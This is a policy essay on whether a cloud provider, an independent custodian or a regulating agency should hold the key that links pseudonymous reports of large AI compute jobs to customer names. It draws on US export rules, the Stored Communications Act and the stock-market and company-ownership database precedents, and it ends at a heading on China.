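# Who should hold the key to unmask cloud compute customers

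## What the key unlocks and who holds customer identities today

Cloud providers rent out processing power over a network. Most customers rent a little, to run a website or store files. A few rent thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, often to train a large artificial intelligence (AI) model, which means adjusting the model's billions of numbers until it does its task well. Processing power on this scale is called compute. Customers with a contract and the money can use it without their own building or chips, and governments have begun to ask who these customers are.

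The direct approach is for the provider to run a know-your-customer check, a duty borrowed from banking to establish and record who a customer is, and then report the customer's name to the government. A pseudonymous report is less intrusive. The provider tells the government that a large job is under way, how large it is and when it began, but gives a code in place of the customer's name. The name stays hidden until there is a reason to reveal it. Linking the code back to the name is called unmasking, the secret that makes this possible is the unmasking key, and whoever holds the key is the custodian.

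No government appears to run such a scheme for compute, so there is no record of how well custodians do the job. Most of the evidence about who the custodian should be has to come from other systems that safeguard names or secrets, and some of those resemble compute reporting much more closely than others.

### Why governments ask and why customers object

The original worry was hacking. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the arm of the US Commerce Department that also runs export controls, proposed the rule *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It describes foreign attackers who rent American servers, use them to steal data or spy, and then move to newly rented servers before investigators catch up. Some rent through foreign resellers that may not track who their customers are, so investigators can have a valid legal demand but no records to obtain. The proposal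 adds the concern that the same attackers could rent enough compute to train an AI model that helps with their attacks or automates them.

A newer motive comes from export controls on chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes how the US has, since October 2022, tightened controls meant to keep Chinese companies from getting the compute that frontier AI needs. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that export controls did not cover providing computing capacity over a network. A company that could not get a license to buy the chips could therefore still rent time on them in a third country.

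An agency can learn much of what it wants from reports of large jobs without knowing customers' names. It can count the jobs, track their growth in size and notice a cluster in an unexpected place. It needs a name only when a particular job looks wrong, which is the basis of the case for pseudonyms.

Suppose a customer rents 10,000 high-end AI chips for 60 days, starting on March 1. The provider reports the number of chips and the dates to the regulating agency under the code P-417, and attaches the customer's name in encrypted form. Each job gets a new code, so the agency cannot link a customer's jobs from the codes alone. The provider, which knows the customer, therefore has to work out the total if someone splits a large job into several small ones.

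If the customer's name appeared in plain text beside those figures, a reader would learn roughly what the customer is willing to spend. Sixty days on 10,000 chips is 14.4 million chip-hours, or about $29 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. An engineer could use the number of chips and the dates to estimate the total computation, and from that guess at the size of the model. The end date could hint at a launch. If the customer had never rented on this scale before, the report would also reveal that it had entered a new line of business. Rivals, investors and suppliers would pay for any of this information.

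The Commerce Department accepts the general point in its own procedures by letting companies that comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule now in effect, mark business secrets as confidential and file a separate public version. Customers and providers have other complaints. When the Department asked for views in 2021 on the plan that became the 2024 proposal, commenters raised the cost of compliance and the demands of European privacy law. Some predicted that a power to block accounts would push foreign customers toward providers based in other countries.

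How well a pseudonym protects a customer depends on the other details in the report. If only four companies in the country could afford the compute reported under P-417, the code hides little. An agency that wanted to protect the customer would have to accept a size range instead of an exact figure, and a month instead of a date.

### How the lock works

Providers hide the customer's name with public-key encryption. The custodian generates two linked numbers, a public key and a private key, and publishes the public one. Anyone can use the public key to scramble a message, but only the private key unscrambles it, and nobody knows a practical way to work out the private key from the public one. The provider computes c = Enc(pk, name, r), where pk is the public key and r is a fresh random number, and sends c along with the report. The custodian can later recover name = Dec(sk, c), where sk is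 the private key. Without r, the same name would always give the same scrambled text, and an official with a list of the fifty companies rich enough to rent 10,000 chips could encrypt all fifty names and see which result matched the one attached to P-417. In the simplest design, the unmasking key is a single private key that unscrambles every name providers have encrypted with the matching public key, so a custodian who can unmask P-417 can also unmask P-416 and P-418.

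Encryption doesn't hide the customer's name from the provider, which entered it, and doesn't ensure that the name is true. Some commenters in 2021 thought identity checks would fail because, as the Bureau of Industry and Security summarizes their view, malicious actors are savvy enough to avoid them. If the customer behind P-417 signed up through a shell company, even a perfectly executed unmasking would reveal only that company's name. The key unlocks only what the provider recorded, so its value depends on how thoroughly the provider checked the customer's identity.

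### Five jobs inside "holding the key"

The phrase "holding the key" runs together five jobs that need not go to the same body.

| Job | What it involves for P-417 | A body that could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the identity records | Checking who the customer is and storing the proof | The cloud provider |
| Holding the key | Guarding the private key and using it on a valid request | An independent custodian |
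| Authorizing an unmasking | Deciding that this particular name may come out | A judge |
| Learning the name | Receiving the name and acting on it | An investigator at the regulating agency |
| Auditing | Checking afterwards that every use of the key had an authorization | An inspector general |

When these jobs are separated, an investigator who finds P-417 suspicious applies to a judge, whose involvement some would call a constitutional necessity. The judge reviews the grounds and signs an order. The custodian checks the signature and decrypts, and the investigator gets one name. The inspector general later compares the judge's orders with the custodian's log. Nobody can unmask a customer alone, at least through the official process. If the agency holds the second, third and fourth jobs, a single office can do it in an afternoon. An emergency may call for this arrangement, but it leaves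 the auditor as the only outsider.

Holding the key and learning the name are the hardest jobs to separate, because whoever decrypts a name ordinarily sees it. The provider can prevent this by encrypting the name twice, first with the investigator's public key and then with the custodian's. The custodian removes the outer layer and passes the still-encrypted name to the investigator, who removes the inner layer and reads it. The investigator cannot start without the custodian, and the custodian learns only that somebody asked about P-417. The drawback is that there is a second key to lose, and the office entitled to read the name years later has to be chosen at the time of reporting. Another option is secret sharing, which divides the private key itself into shares for several bodies.

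Auditing can also go to a body that never sees customers' names, since for most purposes the auditor needs only the code, the date and the authorization. But a log records only what happens on the custodian's own system. Someone who has copied both the private key and the stored reports can decrypt the reports on a laptop without leaving an entry in any log.

Keeping the records is the job people most easily forget, and it creates a way around the key. The provider still has the customer's name in its contracts and billing files. A thief can get the name from these files without breaking the encryption, and so can an official, within the limits US law places on what a provider may tell the government. Control of the records that link codes to names therefore counts as a form of the unmasking key, whatever the cryptography.

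### The law as it stands

Today it is mainly the companies selling the compute that hold customer identities, and how much they know about each customer varies. Commenters told the Commerce Department in 2021 that providers collect no uniform set of data before opening an account, though they normally require an email address and a payment method. A customer who rents 10,000 chips has usually signed a negotiated contract, so the provider probably knows far more about the customer behind P-417 than about someone renting a single server with a credit card.

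The January 2024 proposal would have legally required providers to know this, at least for foreign customers. It rested on two executive orders. Executive Order 13984, of January 2021, told the Department to propose rules requiring American providers to verify foreign customers' identities and keep records securely, with limits on third-party access. Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, added a requirement that providers tell the Department whenever a foreign person paid for a training run that could produce a large model useful for malicious cyber activity. The report had to include at least the person's identity and the existence of the run. Providers would have collected details including the customer's name, address, source of payment and the internet protocol (IP) addresses from which the customer connected. Foreign resellers would have reported to the American provider, which would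 have passed the reports on. The Bureau of Industry and Security left it to the Secretary of Commerce to define and update the technical conditions that made a model reportable.

The rule was still a proposal in January 2025, when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, including its instruction to require reports of training runs. The revocation did not affect Executive Order 13984, so the plan for identity checks kept its legal basis. It is unclear whether the Department still intends to finish that part. The proposed rule binds nobody unless it is finalized, but it is useful here mainly as a record that officials wanted the customer's name reported unencrypted alongside the training run.

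The binding rule, issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, took effect on November 19, 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it applies even though the public can comment until January 19, 2027. Under the rule, a company needs a license to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows that the chips will go into a data center that provides significant compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. Group D:5 is a list of countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that online retailers use to suggest products, are exempt.

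"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 in aggregate total processing performance, or TPP. TPP is the figure by which US export rules rate the power of a chip:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. Bit length is the size of the numbers in those steps, and the 2 is there because each step counts as two operations. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a law-firm note on an earlier rule, equates 790,000,000 TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end AI chips of early 2025, or 15,800 TPP per chip. At that rate, the threshold corresponds to about 760 chips. P-417, with 10,000 such chips, comes to 158,000,000 TPP, about thirteen times the threshold.

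TPP measures the chips' capacity, regardless of how long the customer keeps them. Executive Order 14110 had based its interim threshold for reporting a training run on total computation, set at 10^26 operations. Running at their theoretical top speed, 760 of these chips would need about four years to reach that total. The current threshold therefore covers computing capacity well below what the largest training runs use, but only for customers headquartered in certain countries.

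Under the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to investigate their customers thoroughly and find out whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls them, even through intermediaries. Data centers have to keep checking because, according to Morrison Foerster, the license requirement also applies when a data center that bought its chips for a permitted use later begins to serve a listed customer above the threshold. The threshold can be met across several "linked" data centers that share work as one system, so an operator with many sites has to total each such customer's use across all of them. Data centers that were already providing this service have 90 days from the effective date, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license.

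The rule's reporting duty is narrower than that of the 2024 proposal. The rule newly requires licenses for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion. It exempts buyers with an American headquarters or parent, provided that reports are filed. According to Morrison Foerster, the exporter, re-exporter or transferor must file them, so the reports cover the chips and not the jobs that later run on them. The rule relies for record-keeping on Part 762 of the export regulations, which it also amends. Part 762 has long required companies to keep records of the transactions it covers for five years and to produce them when the Bureau asks. A data center that applies for a license would presumably have to name the customer it wants to serve.

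A separate rule on chip sales to China and Macau, published on January 15 (Federal Register, 2026), allows a license only if the recipient runs its own know-your-customer checks to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely.

Under both the 2024 proposal and the November 2026 rule, the seller of compute keeps the identity records, and the agency can learn names by reading a report or asking for a file. Neither uses pseudonyms, so there is no key to hold, and the agency doesn't need a separate body's authorization to see a name. The agency also may not be a single office with a single purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release for the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) ("super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council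 with writing the rule. Customers therefore have some reason to wonder where their names might go within the government.

### Four ways a custodian can fail

If a statute sets out the circumstances that justify unmasking, P-417 either meets them or does not. A custodian can then fail through insider abuse, capture, or theft, or by not unmasking a customer when the statute justifies it.

Insider abuse is misuse of the key by someone with legitimate access to it. For example, an employee of the custodian might look up P-417 as a favor to a rival company, before buying shares, or out of curiosity. Capture occurs when the custodian comes to serve a government faction, an industry or a competitor instead of its stated purpose. Its leaders then approve unmaskings that the statute does not allow, or fail to act on requests that it does. An auditor who checks that every decryption has a signed authorization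 will probably catch the employee but may well miss capture, because the captured leaders sign the authorizations.

Spies or criminals could steal the private key without an insider's help. A thief who copies it and also obtains the reports can unmask P-417 and every other customer under that key, and the custodian may never notice because its own copy still works. Criminals could sell individual names to competitors or use them for extortion. A foreign intelligence service would more likely want the whole list, which shows who is training large models, on how many chips and since when.

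The custodian may also fail to release the name when P-417 meets the trigger. It may be slow, bankrupt, or afraid of a lawsuit, or it may have lost the key. Safeguards against the other failures tend to make this one more likely. For example, each extra signature required to stop a corrupt insider adds a signer who may be on vacation when an investigator needs the name that night.

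## The case for leaving the key with the cloud provider

If the provider keeps the key, the regulating agency's report on job P-417 contains a code instead of an encrypted name. The provider keeps the list that links codes to customers, so the agency must ask the provider when it wants a name. This arrangement needs no new institution and hardly any cryptography.

The main advantage of leaving the key with the cloud provider is that the provider already knows the customer's name. In the case of P-417, someone signed the contract for 10,000 chips and pays the invoices, which come to about $29 million. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) calls compute providers "inherently record keepers" because they cannot bill customers or manage their machines without keeping records. Drawing on interviews and the privacy policies of six large and small providers, it lists what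 these companies typically collect: legal names, billing addresses, bank and card details, tax numbers, government identity documents, and the IP addresses and devices from which customers connect.

Heim and colleagues think customers can fake much of their identity information, but would find it very hard or impossible to alter the billing records of how many chips they used and for how long. The provider therefore has more reliable evidence of how much computing a customer used than of who the customer is. For the few customers who rent on the largest scale, the paper suggests the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on who ultimately owns the company. A provider can afford that for a few dozen customers.

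Heim and colleagues want governments to use providers as intermediaries, much as they already use airlines to check passengers' identities and banks to watch for laundered money. Providers would secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers are doing and, in some cases, cut off those who break the rules. Heim and colleagues treat record-keeping and reporting as separate duties. They argue that in many cases the provider should hold the information and release it only under existing legal authority, such as a warrant, though regulators might require advance reports of very large training runs. A provider-held key fits this division well, because the agency would receive the report while the provider kept the customer's name in its own files.

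The provider can also answer questions about a customer without naming it, which an outside custodian holding only a decryption key can't do. Suppose the agency suspects that P-417 is an unreported training run. The provider can look at how steadily the chips are working and how they exchange data, and say whether the pattern looks like training or like a finished model serving users. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that distinguished AI jobs across ten model designs with 95% accuracy, but warn that researchers mostly ran the test jobs themselves and that even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer. If the result is doubtful, the provider can ask the customer about it. If the answer satisfies the agency, nobody needs to unmask the customer.

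### An outside custodian adds a copy

Every rival proposal has to deal with the provider's own files. If an independent custodian holds the key to P-417, the name is in two places: encrypted in the report and in plain text in the provider's billing system. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the provider has a 2% chance of leaking the name in a given year and the custodian a 1% chance, and that the two are independent. The chance that at least one of them leaks it is

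1 − (0.98 × 0.99) = 2.98%.

The custodian makes the customer's position slightly worse. It may still be worth having for other reasons, such as its ability to release a name when the provider refuses. But whether the custodian is more trustworthy than the provider matters only if it replaces the provider, and it can do that only if the provider never learns who the customer is.

A cloud provider might be able to rent out a single server without knowing who the customer is. A separate company could check the customer's identity and issue a token, which the provider would accept along with payment through an intermediary. This is much harder for 10,000 chips, because the provider negotiates a contract, risks not being paid, and has its engineers talk to the customer when something breaks. Hiding the customer's identity would also conflict with the identity checks on foreign customers that the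 Commerce Department (2024) proposed but has not made final. It would conflict, too, with the department's export rule in effect since November 19, 2026, which requires data centers to find out whether anyone in China or another listed country owns or controls a customer.

Providers will probably have to learn more about their customers in the coming years. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note, advises companies to prepare to verify customers and keep records of individual transactions. According to the note, cloud companies have based their compliance work on the old, looser view of export controls for nearly twenty years, so some may have little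 information about their foreign customers.

The argument that the provider already knows its customers fails when a customer rents through a reseller. The provider then knows the reseller but not the customer, and the key is in the reseller's billing system. A rule that left names with "the provider" would have to specify which of the two companies it means.

### What a provider may tell the government

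Leaving a customer's name with a private company protects the customer only if the company cannot freely hand it over. In the United States, the main barrier is section 2702 of title 18 of the US Code, part of the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It forbids companies that offer storage or processing to the public over a network from knowingly giving a government body records about a customer, unless an exception applies. A company that rents out chips to anyone fits that description fairly well. One that builds a data center for a single tenant may not be serving "the public" and could fall outside the law.

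A provider can release records with the customer's consent or where necessary to protect its own rights or property. The government can compel disclosure with a subpoena or court order. Under the text published by FindLaw, a provider may also release communications to a government body if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. A similar exception covers customer records, including names.

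The restriction covers only American federal, state and local government bodies, so section 2702 does not stop a provider from volunteering a customer's name to a foreign government or another company. A private custodian could therefore receive names without any change to the Act, while Commerce would need an exception. The pseudonymous report might need one too, because a court could decide that the size and dates of P-417 are "information pertaining to" a customer even without the name. Providers could try to avoid the problem by writing customers' consent into their contracts, but Congress could settle it more cleanly.

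A House bill, the *Cloud Security Act* (2026), H.R. 9546, would make one such exception. It concerns the two lists of exceptions in section 2702, one for communications and the other for customer records. Its sponsors are Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House select committee on China. According to *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), a press release from Gottheimer's office, the bill would let providers report to Commerce when they suspect that customers associated with US adversaries are misusing their services. At present, a company that does so takes a legal risk even if it believes that a foreign adversary is exploiting its platform.

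In the release, Gottheimer describes legal clarity for companies that want to report, while Moolenaar says the bill will require them to verify their users' identities. The official title includes the phrase "exceptions for notifications to the United States Government", which fits Gottheimer's description better. The sponsors announced the bill on June 26, 2026 and introduced it on June 30, when the House referred it to the Judiciary Committee. The official record, dated July 6, lists no later action. Members of Congress often attach stalled bills to the annual defense bill, but Gottheimer's five amendments on the floor list in the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* deal with other subjects.

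Under the bill, a provider that suspected P-417 could give Commerce the name without a request from the agency or a judge's approval. For customers with links to an adversary country, the provider would both hold the name and decide when to release it. Even an independent custodian with perfect safeguards couldn't prevent this, because the provider wouldn't need the custodian's key.

### The precedent from the stock market

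US securities regulators have already tried collecting customers' names centrally, and have largely gone back to leaving people's names with their brokers. In 2012, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered the exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of orders and trades in US stocks and options. Investigators would use it to follow one customer's trading across many brokers and markets. Under the original plan, brokers would have reported enough personal information to identify every customer.

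The SEC reduced the requirement in two steps. In a filing published in the Federal Register (2025), CAT LLC, the company through which the exchanges run the database, describes both steps and proposes a third.

| Date | Change | Identifying details left in the central database |
|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | The SEC approves the original plan | Names, addresses, dates of birth, Social Security numbers, account numbers |
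| March 2020 | The SEC exempts brokers from reporting Social Security numbers, full dates of birth and account numbers | Names, addresses, years of birth, a customer code |
| February 2025 | The SEC exempts names, addresses and years of birth for most individuals | A customer code for those individuals; names and addresses for companies |
| March 2025 | CAT LLC proposes to extend the exemption to all customers and delete the old data | A customer code, without names or addresses |

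The customer code keeps the database useful by letting an investigator see that accounts at three brokers belong to one person without knowing who it is. A broker runs a customer's Social Security number through a mathematical transformation and reports only the result. The database operator transforms that result again to produce the code, and the same number always yields the same code. The second step has to stay secret because there are only a billion possible nine-digit numbers. Anyone who could run both transformations would hold a kind of unmasking key, since they could try every number and see which code it produces.

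When investigators want a name, they ask the broker. Katten's *SEC Grants Further Relief from Including Personally Identifiable Information*, a law firm's note, explains that regulators can use "Bluesheets" (standard requests for trading records) or other regulatory requests. Both the SEC and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, described this as a return to the request-and-response system that investigators used before the database existed.

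The SEC granted the February 2025 exemption for security reasons. Markets Media's *SEC Removes Personally Identifiable Information from CAT* (2025) reports that the Commission feared criminals could use names, addresses and years of birth stolen in a breach to impersonate a customer or a broker and get into the customer's account. SIFMA (2025), the securities industry's trade association, welcomed the decision and said it had raised strong concerns for a decade.

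This is the best precedent for a provider-held key. Regulators with a large central database decided that they could do most of their work with codes and that the names were safer elsewhere. CAT LLC argued that the code still let regulators follow a customer across brokers, one of the database's main purposes. It also expected its broader proposal to save about $12 million a year, which may have made it easier to accept keeping the names elsewhere.

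Compute regulators could copy the code as well. If P-417 is a code for a single job, the agency cannot see that the same customer is running two more jobs at other providers, each just below the reporting threshold. A shared customer code would let the agency see the pattern while the providers kept the names. It would also weaken the pseudonym, because each report under the same code would give an observer another clue to the customer's identity.

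But the February exemption covers only people, and customers who rent 10,000 chips are companies. The exemption also reflects a fear of account theft, which is not the main worry for an AI company that wants to hide the size of its next training run. CAT LLC's proposal to remove companies' names is a closer parallel to cloud compute, though cost is part of the argument for it.

Brokers also have much less freedom to refuse than a cloud provider would. They must be registered to do business, and a condition of registration is that their regulators can demand records, usually without going to a judge. The audit trail is good evidence that a regulator can work with names stored elsewhere, but it doesn't show what would happen if the company storing them had a real choice about releasing them.

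### When the provider is also a competitor

Several of the largest cloud providers build AI models or own stakes in companies that do. Google trains its own models, and Heim and colleagues point to Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Anthropic's ties with Amazon and Google. They note that competition authorities in the US and Britain had begun to look into such relationships. The customer behind P-417 may be renting chips from a competitor, which would also be responsible for keeping the customer's identity secret.

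Heim and colleagues expect that giving providers a regulatory role would have only a limited effect on competition, because the rules would apply only to providers with large-scale AI infrastructure and to customers whose jobs cost tens of millions of dollars or more. This is not very reassuring, because those customers are the most likely to compete with their provider.

Moving the unmasking key to a custodian would not keep any information from the provider's AI division, because the provider already knows that this customer has rented 10,000 chips for 60 days. A customer who fears its provider should negotiate limits on which of the provider's employees can see its account, or rent from somebody else.

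This reply addresses what the provider knows but not how it might act. A provider allowed to volunteer customers' names could report a competitor on little evidence. The Cloud Security Act would reduce this risk by covering only customers associated with adversaries, which should protect a purely American competitor. A provider could also be slow to answer questions about a company in which it has invested billions of dollars.

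The provider's own training runs are the hardest case. Heim and colleagues insist that an AI company should not escape the rules by labeling its jobs internal use. But if Google reported a job in its own data centers under a pseudonym and kept the key, it alone would control whether anyone could learn that the job was its own. Marking the report "internal" would identify Google as the customer. It seems better to have providers report their own large jobs openly. They would lose some secrecy that their customers enjoy, which is a reasonable tradeoff for running the scheme.

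### Warning or protecting a valued customer

An agency that asks a provider for the name behind P-417 reveals its suspicion. The provider might warn the customer, out of loyalty or to keep a $29 million account. The customer could then delete files, move the job to another country or call its lawyers. The Stored Communications Act doesn't generally forbid such a warning unless a court orders the provider to keep quiet, and big cloud companies commonly promise to tell customers about government demands when the law allows.

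Banks face the same temptation to warn their customers, and US law prohibits them from telling customers about the suspicious activity reports they file. Congress could similarly prohibit cloud providers from telling customers about unmasking requests, with penalties large enough to outweigh the value of the account. That would deter a company's management, but it would be less effective against a salesperson who is close to the customer.

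A provider could also protect a customer by lying. It might give the agency the name of a harmless subsidiary, or claim that its records were incomplete. A cryptographic commitment would make the first of these much harder. When the provider files the report, it picks a long random number r and sends the agency

h = H(name, r),

where H is a hash function, a calculation that turns any input into a short string that nobody can practically reverse. The agency cannot read the name from h, and r again prevents it from testing a list of likely companies. If the agency later demands the name, the provider has to supply both the name and r, and the agency repeats the calculation. A different name would give a different h. The provider is therefore held to the name it recorded on the first day, and there is no central decryption key for anyone to steal.

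A commitment doesn't help if the provider refuses to answer, goes bankrupt or loses r, and it doesn't stop the provider from warning the customer. An outside custodian has an advantage in both respects, because it can decrypt a name without the provider's knowledge or cooperation. How much that advantage matters depends on how often the agency needs secrecy. If most inquiries concern a missing form, the customer will hear about them anyway, but the agency would want to keep an inquiry into a suspected Chinese military customer secret.

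### Telling real demands from forged ones

A provider that releases names on request has to know who is asking. Criminals have repeatedly exploited emergency data requests by posing as police. In a genuine request, police ask a company for customer information immediately, without a court order, because somebody's life is in danger. The company has little time to check, and someone might die if it refuses.

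In mid-2021, Apple and Meta gave customers' addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses to hackers posing as police, Bloomberg reported in March 2022. Federal prosecutors in Brooklyn said that between February and May 2022, a member of a group called ViLE broke into a Bangladeshi police officer's email account and used it to write to American social media companies. One of them handed over a user's home address, email address and telephone number. In November 2024, the FBI was still warning companies that criminals were using hacked government email accounts to obtain user data.

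The problem also occurs outside emergencies. In the fall of 2023, Verizon gave a woman's address and phone logs to a man who had sent it a forged search warrant, according to court records reported by 404 Media. All these cases involved consumer accounts and harmed private individuals, not AI companies. But an impostor seeking the name behind P-417 could try the same trick, and forging a government letter would be easier than breaking into a data center.

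Forgers have succeeded partly because so many real police forces send requests. The United States alone has roughly 18,000 law enforcement agencies, and a clerk at Apple cannot know them all. A compute scheme could let only one office make requests. The office would sign each request with a private key, and the provider would check the signature with the matching public key before anyone opened the customer's file. A hacker could not produce the signature with a stolen email password, but could with a stolen signing key, so the office would have to guard that key carefully and the provider should still call a known number to confirm.

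A forger could still bypass the compute scheme by going to the provider's ordinary emergency desk and claiming that a customer was about to kill someone. Moving the unmasking key to an outside custodian would not close this route, because the provider would still have the customer's name in its billing files. But under the emergency exception a provider "may" disclose, so it can refuse. It could bar the emergency desk from releasing the names of its largest compute customers and allow only two senior employees, acting together, to do so. With a few dozen such customers, this would add very little work, but it could delay disclosure in a real emergency if one of the two employees could not be reached.

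## The case for the regulating agency

If the regulating agency holds the key, the provider encrypts the name behind P-417 with the agency's public key and sends it with the report. The agency can then read the name without asking anyone. The provider cannot refuse, stall or warn the customer, because it never learns that the agency has looked.

This arrangement is also fast. P-417 runs for 60 days, from March 1 to April 29. If an analyst finds something wrong on April 10 and getting the name takes three weeks, the name arrives on May 1, when the customer has finished and may have moved the model elsewhere. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) made a similar complaint in *Beneficial Ownership Information Access and Safeguards* (2023), which explained why investigators needed a database of company owners. FinCEN said that without one, an investigator who wants a grand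 jury subpoena must first persuade a prosecutor's office to open a grand jury investigation, then work out whom to serve, and that sometimes nobody has recorded the owner.

Fast unmasking matters less for compute than this suggests, because the agency can order the provider to pause the job under code P-417 and learn the customer's name later. The name becomes urgent when the customer could start again at another provider, because that provider would need to know whom to turn away.

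The agency also receives reports from every provider, so it is well placed to catch a customer who splits a job. At the chips' theoretical top speed, P-417 comes to about 5 × 10^25 operations, half the threshold in the revoked Executive Order 14110. A customer who ran one such job at each of two providers would reach the threshold, but the agency would see two separate codes and would not know they belonged to the same customer unless it decrypted both names. With the key, it could run a program that decrypts every name, adds up each customer's jobs and shows analysts only the codes of customers above the threshold. But the key would then be in constant use on a working computer, where it is much easier to steal than in a safe.

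### What Egan and Heim proposed

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, who later co-wrote *Governing Through the Cloud*, proposed an early plan for this kind of oversight in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They wanted the Commerce Department to set up a new unit for AI regulation. Providers would identify any customer approaching a set threshold of total computation, along with its directors and owners, and keep the records. Providers would also track each customer's chip-hours, with warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold.

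Commerce would receive a name only if the customer matched a "high-risk" profile the government had defined in advance. The profile might cover companies under US sanctions or export restrictions, owners or directors with strong ties to a country of concern, money from an unclear source, and requests for far more compute than leading models normally need. The new unit could order a provider to pause or stop serving a customer who broke the rules, and could fine providers that deliberately ignored their duties.

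Egan and Heim's plan doesn't use pseudonyms. Commerce would learn the names of suspicious customers and very little about the rest, whereas under pseudonymous reporting it sees every large job but no names. Their plan has a clear advantage for customers, which is that officials would find it harder to single out a company because the provider applies criteria written before the customer appeared.

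Egan and Heim relied mainly on the providers to catch jobs split across accounts or providers. Each provider would look for one customer posing as several, and providers would share information to find customers who use more than one of them. US antitrust law may restrict such sharing between competitors, so they ask the government for guidance on what is allowed. An agency that could read the customers' names would make this sharing unnecessary. Split jobs may be only a modest threat anyway, because developers prefer one large, tightly connected cluster to scattered machines.

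Egan and Heim also suggested that a government team could investigate customers itself and make spot checks, since so few companies rent on this scale. Such checks may be the best reason to let an agency see names, because a custodian who never decrypts a name cannot discover that it belongs to a shell company. The history of bank reporting suggests that somebody has to check. Egan and Heim recount that American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports.

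Egan and Heim were not sure that an agency's staff could tell a worrying report from a harmless one, though the usual argument for an agency assumes they can. They expected providers to know much more than the new regulator, and wanted the regulator to bring in outside experts so that it would not depend on the industry's judgment.

A more recent proposal, Gottheimer's draft bill *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would share names more widely. Commerce would require providers to verify their foreign customers. If a customer had links to certain foreign entities, the provider would send the verification to the intelligence agencies and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Several agencies would have the customer's name from the start, with no court step.

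### Who may search the US company-ownership database

FinCEN already keeps names confidential on behalf of other agencies. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most American companies to report their real owners to the bureau, which stores the reports in a nonpublic database. The main protection is the rule on who may see them, which currently sets different conditions for different users (eCFR, *Availability of beneficial ownership information reported under this part*).

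| Who wants the record | What they need | Court authorization |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies doing national security, intelligence or law enforcement work | A written certification with specific reasons | No |
| Treasury staff | Official duties that require access, or tax administration | No |
| State, local and tribal law enforcement | A certification that the record is relevant to an investigation | Yes |
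| Foreign police, prosecutors and judges | A request through a federal agency, under a treaty or from a trusted country | No US court |
| Banks | The company's consent | No |

A county detective therefore needs a court's permission to see a record that a federal agent can see without it. If Congress copied these rules for compute, an export-control investigator at Commerce would almost certainly fall in the first row.

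Once a federal agency has signed an agreement and its head has certified its safeguards, its authorized staff can enter a justification and search without FinCEN approving each search beforehand. The agency must keep a permanent record of who asked, when and why, audit its own use every year, and limit access to trained staff who need it. FinCEN checks a sample of the searches each month for weak justifications or search terms that don't fit the stated reason.

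Congress ordered its own auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to audit these protections annually for seven years. In the first audit, GAO counted 100 staff at four agencies who had access in October 2024, and nearly 1,700 searches. The second, GAO's *Illicit Finance* (2026), reports that FinCEN's monthly reviews had found no misuse through March 2026. This is mildly encouraging, but the reviewers compare a search with the reason the searcher typed, so a plausible lie would probably pass.

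GAO did find lapses. Some of FinCEN's own staff had access even though no senior official had signed their forms, but the officials said they had approved it. A coding error stopped the automatic deletion of inactive accounts for about a month in 2025. FinCEN also had no written rule on what kind of violation would make an agency lose its access, though it was drafting one in March 2026.

In June 2025, 104 of FinCEN's own staff and contractors also had access to the system. Only eight used it to investigate possible violations, while 65 ran the system, maintained it or staffed its help center. Encryption would help, because technicians can maintain a database of encrypted names without being able to read them.

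The government has since removed most of the database's purpose. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted all American companies and owners, which cut the number of companies required to report from about 32.5 million to about 124,000. Searches stayed low, and three of the six agencies in the pilot program left it. But a year after the exemption the database still held about 16.4 million searchable reports, only about 15,000 of them from foreign companies.

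In August 2026 FinCEN made the exemption permanent. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, foreign companies registered in the United States must still report their foreign owners, and FinCEN will delete the data it holds on Americans. Twenty-one attorneys general sued on October 27 to stop both the exemption and the deletion, which FinCEN plans to finish by February 2027, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026). The law firm Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* says it is unclear whether the deletion has begun.

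A compute statute should set in advance a date for deleting customers' names. Once an agency no longer needs the names, it has little reason to delete them quickly, and as the lawsuit shows, someone may by then have a good reason to want them kept.

### China's network numbers

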